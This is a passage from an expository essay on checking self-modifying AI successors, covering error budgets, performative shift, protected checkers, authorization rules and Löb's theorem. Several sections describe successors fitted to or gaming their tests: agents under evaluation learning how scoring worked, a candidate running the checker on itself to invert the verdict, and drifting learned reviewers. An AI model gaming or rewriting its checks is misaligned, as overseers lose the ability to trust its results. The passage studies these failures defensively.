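Two policies from the same study control errors over the whole series of updates. One limits the expected number of bad approvals. If that number is at most 0.05, the probability of any bad approval is also at most 5%, which is the same kind of guarantee that the Statistical Gödel Machine provides. The other limits ratios of bad approvals to approvals. Both policies use alpha-investing, and in the simulations both controlled bio-creep while approving nearly as many beneficial updates. This result is more encouraging than the simulation with small gains, in which the budget reduced utility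 by three-quarters. The loss from a budget evidently depends on how large the available improvements are and how much data each test can use.

Wu and colleagues require each successor to be strictly better than the last, so there are no permitted losses to accumulate. This prevents that kind of decline only if a single score captures everything that matters. Otherwise, a long line of successors could lose an ability completely even as their average scores keep rising.

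These guarantees also assume a constant patient population, although Feng and colleagues expected real populations to change. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that the earlier policies control errors only if the data come from the same distribution over the entire period. This condition is less likely to hold over a longer line of successors.

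## What if the successor can influence the check?

Every bound on an error rate assumes that the test samples the behaviour that matters and that the successor does not influence the result. Both assumptions can fail even when the statistics are correct. A changing patient population can violate the first, and adopting the successor can do the same by changing the tasks it faces. The search that produced the successor may also have fitted it to the test, and a successor with enough access can rewrite the testing program.

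### Conditions that change after adoption

Suppose the register task now comes as a stream of puzzles, each with its own sum and product. In a very large test, a successor loses on 1% of the puzzles. That is below the break-even risk, so the predecessor adopts the successor. Users then notice how good it is and bring it harder puzzles. Its loss rate rises to 3%, and the handover now loses money, even though the test correctly measured the loss rate on the old puzzles.

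If new puzzles replace a fraction d of the old ones, the loss rate can rise by as much as d, because the successor might lose on every new puzzle and might have won on every puzzle that was replaced. The break-even loss rate is about 1.96%, so replacing just under 1% of the stream can eliminate the margin.

Performative prediction is the study of programs whose adoption changes the data they later face. Sengupta builds on a theorem from a 2020 paper by Juan Perdomo and colleagues. They measure the effect by a sensitivity ε, meaning that changing a program's settings by one unit moves the distribution of the data by at most ε units. Suppose developers keep retraining the program on the data its last version brought about. If the loss function is smooth and curves upwards everywhere, a shift of one unit in the data moves the best settings by at most L units, where L depends on the function's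 shape. Each round of retraining then changes the settings by at most εL times as much as the round before. If εL is 0.5, a first change of 1 leads to changes of at most 0.5, 0.25 and so on, and the settings converge. If εL is above 1, the changes can grow. Convergence means only that retraining no longer alters the program, which may by then be worse than the one it replaced.

### Correcting for the shift an edit causes

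Sengupta's certificate system, from July 2026, keeps a language model frozen and modifies only what surrounds it. To judge an edit to the agent's prompts, tools or step limits, the system runs the old and new versions on the same batch of tasks and scores each run from 0 to 1. It accepts the edit if

(lower bound on the average gain) − ε × W ≥ −t.

The lower bound comes from an anytime-valid comparison at a level set by an error budget. W is the Wasserstein distance between the old and new scores, which is the smallest average change that would turn the old scores into the new ones. The user chooses the sensitivity ε and the tolerance t.

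Suppose an edit raises the average score from 0.60 to 0.70, the lower bound on the gain is 0.06, and W is 0.10. If ε is 0.3, the deduction is 0.03 and the edit passes. If ε is 0.7, the deduction is 0.07, so the corrected bound is −0.01 and the edit passes only if t is at least 0.01.

This is a strange guard against later changes. W is never smaller than the rise in the average score, so the better an edit does, the more the rule deducts. If ε is 1 or more, the deduction cancels the whole measured gain, and no edit can get a corrected bound above zero. An edit that leaves the scores unchanged gets no deduction, even if it will later attract very different tasks. Both versions run on the same batch, so W contains no direct information about the tasks that adoption will bring. A positive t also admits slightly harmful edits, and these losses can add up over a long line of successors.

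Sengupta tested the system on 52 tasks from SWE-bench Verified with five language models. Each model solved between one and six more tasks with the system's algorithms on than with them off. GPT-5.5 solved 34 with them on and 29 in a control run that kept only the scaffolding. These runs left out the rule for accepting edits because a round of it took about 90 minutes, compared with about 7 for everything else. In a separate run with only that rule switched on, the system accepted no edits, so the agent stayed in the control configuration. It still solved 36 tasks, more than the 34 solved with the algorithms on. Sengupta attributes this to luck. If that is right, luck can change the score by seven tasks, from 29 to 36, which is more than the five-task gain from the algorithms. The runs also provide no evidence about the correction for shift, since the system never adopted an edit that could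 have caused one.

Sengupta describes the rule as "an empirical construct we do not prove safe" when the system proposes its own edits. The theorem behind the Statistical Gödel Machine still holds if the proposer learns from earlier results, provided that each confirmation is valid for the candidate it tests. The rule lacks a test that stays valid when the edit changes the conditions. Such a test would require a known upper limit on ε, and Sengupta states that nobody can make a guaranteed estimate of ε during operation. The system also widens its bound when the old program's results show a trend, but the underlying test was designed for trends that come from outside the system.

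### Candidates fitted to the test

Fresh data can expose a candidate that won by luck, but they don't help if the test measures the wrong thing. Moser and colleagues construct a sequence of successors in which, even without an adversary, each one is worse than the last and still passes an error-free test.

For example, a test might count how many of ten puzzles a program solves within a time limit. The first program solves all ten but always runs over the limit, so it scores 0. Its successor solves the first puzzle immediately, gets the tenth wrong, and still solves the other eight too slowly, so it scores 1 despite solving only nine puzzles. Each later successor solves one more puzzle immediately and gets one more wrong. After five handovers, the score has risen from 0 to 5, while the number of puzzles solved has fallen from ten to five. Moser and colleagues suggest occasionally repeating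 the test with a longer limit, which would reveal the loss. This helps a predecessor only if someone can still reverse the handover.

A candidate can also be fitted to the test because it, or whatever proposes it, has learned about the test. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, August 2026) reports that the research organisations METR and Redwood Research found that agents under evaluation had put effort into learning how the scoring worked.

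In the extreme case, a candidate runs the checker on itself and does the opposite of the verdict. A time limit prevents this, because the checker has to simulate the candidate for the full time allowed, so the candidate can't finish running the checker in time. Hiding the checker's code also makes such a candidate harder to build, but Moser and colleagues call this a defence against a specific attacker, not a repair of the guarantee. The candidate that defeats the checker still exists, and a proposer can learn to predict the checker from its past verdicts. An error rate measured on a proposer's early candidates may therefore be far too low for the candidates it submits after a thousand verdicts.

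Sengupta's system handles this by separating the tests that guide the search from those that measure the result. The agent writes its own tests from a bug report, keeps only those that fail on the unrepaired code, and works until they pass. The official tests run once, at the end, and can reveal a repair fitted too closely to the agent's own tests. This protection weakens if the official scores then determine which agent is kept, because they then guide the search too.

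Learned evaluators are especially unreliable here. In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) had four automated reviewers judge papers by the same AI writer, and acceptance rates ranged from 1% to 64%. The most lenient reviewer accepted AI-generated papers 1.4 to 1.9 times as often as human-written ones. To correct this, they collected the AI-generated papers that a replaced reviewer had accepted, and rewarded later reviewers for rejecting them. The search then found a reviewer that treated human and AI papers about equally. However, the method also rewards reviewers for rejecting any paper in the collection that deserved acceptance.

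### A checker that no successor may rewrite

If a successor can edit the checker, no property of the original checker protects anyone. The obvious remedy is to evaluate successors with a checker they may not rewrite. In *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) built agents that write mathematical proofs for the proof assistant Lean. An agent may rewrite its prompts, tools, workflow and even the code that proposes later rewrites, but not the runtime that verifies proofs and keeps the scores.

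The runtime doesn't rely on anything the agent reports about its own success:

- It checks each returned proof again, together with the original statement of the problem.
- It rejects proofs that contain commands which could substitute a different theorem, or placeholders that stand in for a missing argument.
- It runs the agent's code in a separate process on a copy of the workspace, and it reverts or rejects changes to protected files.

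Over 15 generations, the share of 244 held-out problems that the agents solved rose from 12.7% to 45.1%. The agents had some influence on which problems they trained on. Once every agent in a generation had solved a problem, fixed rules could replace it with another, or with a harder one if the best agent had mastered that level. A run with an unchanging set of problems reached 32.0%. Each figure comes from a single run.

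Lean guarantees that the proofs it accepts are correct, but it doesn't guarantee a good choice of successor. One ninth-generation agent scored high on the training problems yet solved only 11.9% of the held-out problems, slightly fewer than the original agent. Lean had accepted every proof the agent got credit for.

A protected checker can also depend on more software than it seems to. Several of the evolved agents began using `native_decide`, a Lean command that settles a claim by running compiled code. Anyone who accepts such a proof must trust Lean's compiler as well as the small kernel that checks ordinary proofs. Li and colleagues report no false proof that got through this way, but selecting agents for higher scores does not discourage them from relying on the parts of a system that are hardest to inspect.

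Someone also has to stop a successor from starting work without passing the check. Zhu and Wang (2026) propose rules for this in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* and prove a theorem that excludes self-certification. Under the rules, a successor becomes active only if an outside authority authorises it and at least one approving certifier answers to a different controller from the program that proposed the successor. Three certifiers run by the successor's controller don't count as independent, even if they have different names.

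The rules also prevent a successor from gaining power through the handover. If a program with a $100 spending limit splits into two successors that each inherit the limit, they can spend $200 together. Zhu and Wang make the successors share what is left of the original limit. Authority passes from the old program to the new one in a single step, so they never both hold it. If someone restores an earlier version, it needs new approval, and the money it has already spent still counts against its limit.

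These theorems assume that every protected action passes through a broker that the agent can't bypass, and that nobody can forge the records. The prototype compares the declared controllers but doesn't verify signatures. Zhu and Wang also exclude the quality of the certifier's judgement from their guarantee. If an independent certifier relies on 60 test tasks, its independence doesn't add to the evidence from those tasks. Certifiers with different controllers can also make the same mistakes, as separately written programs did in Knight and Leveson's experiment.

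### Modifications that carry proofs

In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, an invited paper at the logic conference LICS, Amin (2026) argues that programs can safely have wide freedom to modify themselves if every modification comes with a proof. Earlier programming languages let a program change the rules by which it ran, and researchers largely gave up on them because nobody could predict what such a program would do. Amin thinks another attempt is justified because proof checkers have become practical and language models can write proofs.

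Amin's example is an interpreter, a program that runs other programs, with an editable rule for applying functions. The expression (+ 1 2) applies addition to 1 and 2 and gives 3. One proposed change would make a number in first position multiply the numbers after it, so that (2 3 4) gives 24. The gate requires a Lean proof that the change is a conservative extension, which here means that programs that already worked keep their results. Such a proof exists, because (+ 1 2) still gives 3, so the gate admits the change. It refuses a change that would double every numeric result, because (+ 1 2) would then give 6.

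Requiring a proof deals well with candidates fitted to the test. A valid proof establishes its conclusion whether a person, a language model or a blind search produced it, so the proposer gains nothing by predicting how the gate will judge a candidate. But the proof covers only the stated property. A conservative extension can be useless or slow, and nobody has a formal statement of "better at repairing software" that such a gate could use.

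Such a gate must also reject some real improvements. Moser and colleagues point out that a program could list every change a proof-checking gate would accept, by trying all possible proofs in turn. No program can list all real improvements, because some changes are improvements only because the old program never produces an answer. The gate must therefore miss infinitely many improvements. If it missed only finitely many, a program could list them all by adding a finite table of the missed ones to the gate's list.

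### Does Löb's theorem return at the checker?

A permanent ban on changing the checker would prevent repairs. When AI systems found three soundness problems in Lean, its developers had to change the checker to fix them. If a successor may sometimes replace its checker, the predecessor needs grounds for trusting the replacement, and Löb's theorem might again be an obstacle. Arguably, this depends on whether the predecessor approves a particular replacement or all future ones.

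Suppose that the predecessor approves one particular replacement, such as a faster routine for checking pairs in the original register task. It has to prove:

- For all x and y, if the new checker accepts x and y, then x and y sum to 8 and have the product 12.

As with a model checker, the claim is about a routine that always halts, so Löb's theorem doesn't block a proof, and PA can prove the claim from the routine's code. The same is true of a betting test, and Ville's inequality limits the test's error rate no matter who proposed it.

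Suppose the predecessor wants to approve in advance whatever checker its successor will endorse. Let G(V) be the claim that checker V accepts only winning pairs, and let the successor endorse V when it has proved G(V) in a theory T. The predecessor then needs □G(V) → G(V) for every V, which is part of the soundness schema for T. If the predecessor also reasons in T, then by Löb's theorem it can prove this implication only for checkers where it can already prove G(V). If V accepts every pair, G(V) is false, so a consistent T cannot prove the implication, and the predecessor cannot rule out that its successor will endorse V.

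The argument is right about both cases, but the same line of successors can involve both. If each successor replaces its checker only after proving that the particular replacement is good, every step is an instance of the harmless case. But the first predecessor has to decide whether to start the line without knowing which replacements its successors will choose, so for it the whole line is an instance of the case that Löb's theorem blocks. Separate proofs therefore help most if the predecessor, or a person, is still there to check each one.

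However, the general case does not require full soundness. A finite calculation would expose any losing pair that V accepted, so consistency is enough for G(V), as it is for "never lose $1,000". A predecessor that can prove T consistent can therefore prove that every checker its successor endorses in this way accepts only winning pairs. The predecessor still needs a different theory from its successor's, but Fallenstein's endless sequence of sound theories, each of which proves the next consistent, shows that such steps can continue indefinitely. Consistency is not enough for a promise that the checker will eventually approve some improvement.

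Löb's theorem can also apply to a particular replacement if that replacement is itself a proof checker. The checker halts on every proof, but proofs can be any length, so the claim that everything it accepts is true is the soundness schema for its theory. *Developments in Formal Proofs* (2014) describes how researchers verified the proof assistant HOL within HOL. They had to add an axiom to construct a model of HOL's logic, so they used a stronger system to verify a weaker one, as in the countdown of proof-based agents.

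Proof checkers can avoid this by proving a weaker claim. *Metamath Zero* (2019) describes Milawa, a theorem prover in which a simple verifier A proves that a more powerful verifier B is correct, B does the same for C, and so on. Here "correct" can mean that anything B accepts also has a proof that A would accept. B might then accept much shorter proofs, but no new theorems. A theory can prove this about B without proving its own soundness. The chain can continue without losing strength, but it never establishes whether A's theory is sound.

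People therefore have to trust the first checker on other grounds. *Specifying verified x86 software from scratch* (2019) gives the practical reason, which is that a bug in a theorem prover might let it prove that it has no bugs. The paper proposes making the first checker small enough for people to inspect.

### Replacing a checker on evidence

A predecessor could also settle for high credence that its successor's later checkers will be good. Armstrong's counterexample shows that Löb's theorem has no general version for high credence, so the theorem doesn't rule this out. The predecessor would then need evidence about how well new checkers turn out.

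Iacob and colleagues' system lets a new reviewer replace the current one only at set times. In the basic version, the new reviewer must also score higher on the anchor, a fixed set of cases with known answers. If the scores are exact, accuracy on the anchor rises with every replacement. If each score can be off by up to η, a replacement can lower accuracy by up to 2η. With η at 5 percentage points, a reviewer that is right on 80% of the cases might score 75%, and a challenger that is right on 71% might score 76% and replace it. Five replacements in a row that each lose 9 points could reduce accuracy from 80% to 35%.

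A checker can make real progress on the anchor and still be nearly useless. In one run, seven code reviewers succeeded the original one in turn. Six of them accepted more than 80% of the faulty patches. The last, which had by far the highest anchor score, accepted 21% of the faulty patches but only 35% of the good ones. About 75% of the patches it judged were good, compared with about 83% of those it accepted. A predecessor that relied on its approval would therefore gain only about 8 percentage points of credence that a patch was good.

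Iacob and colleagues accept that the anchor limits what their method can achieve, since a weak or biased anchor lets the reviewers drift. The method can allow reviewers to change only because the anchor stays fixed. The anchor now serves as the protected checker, so an agent that could relabel the anchor's cases could promote any reviewer.
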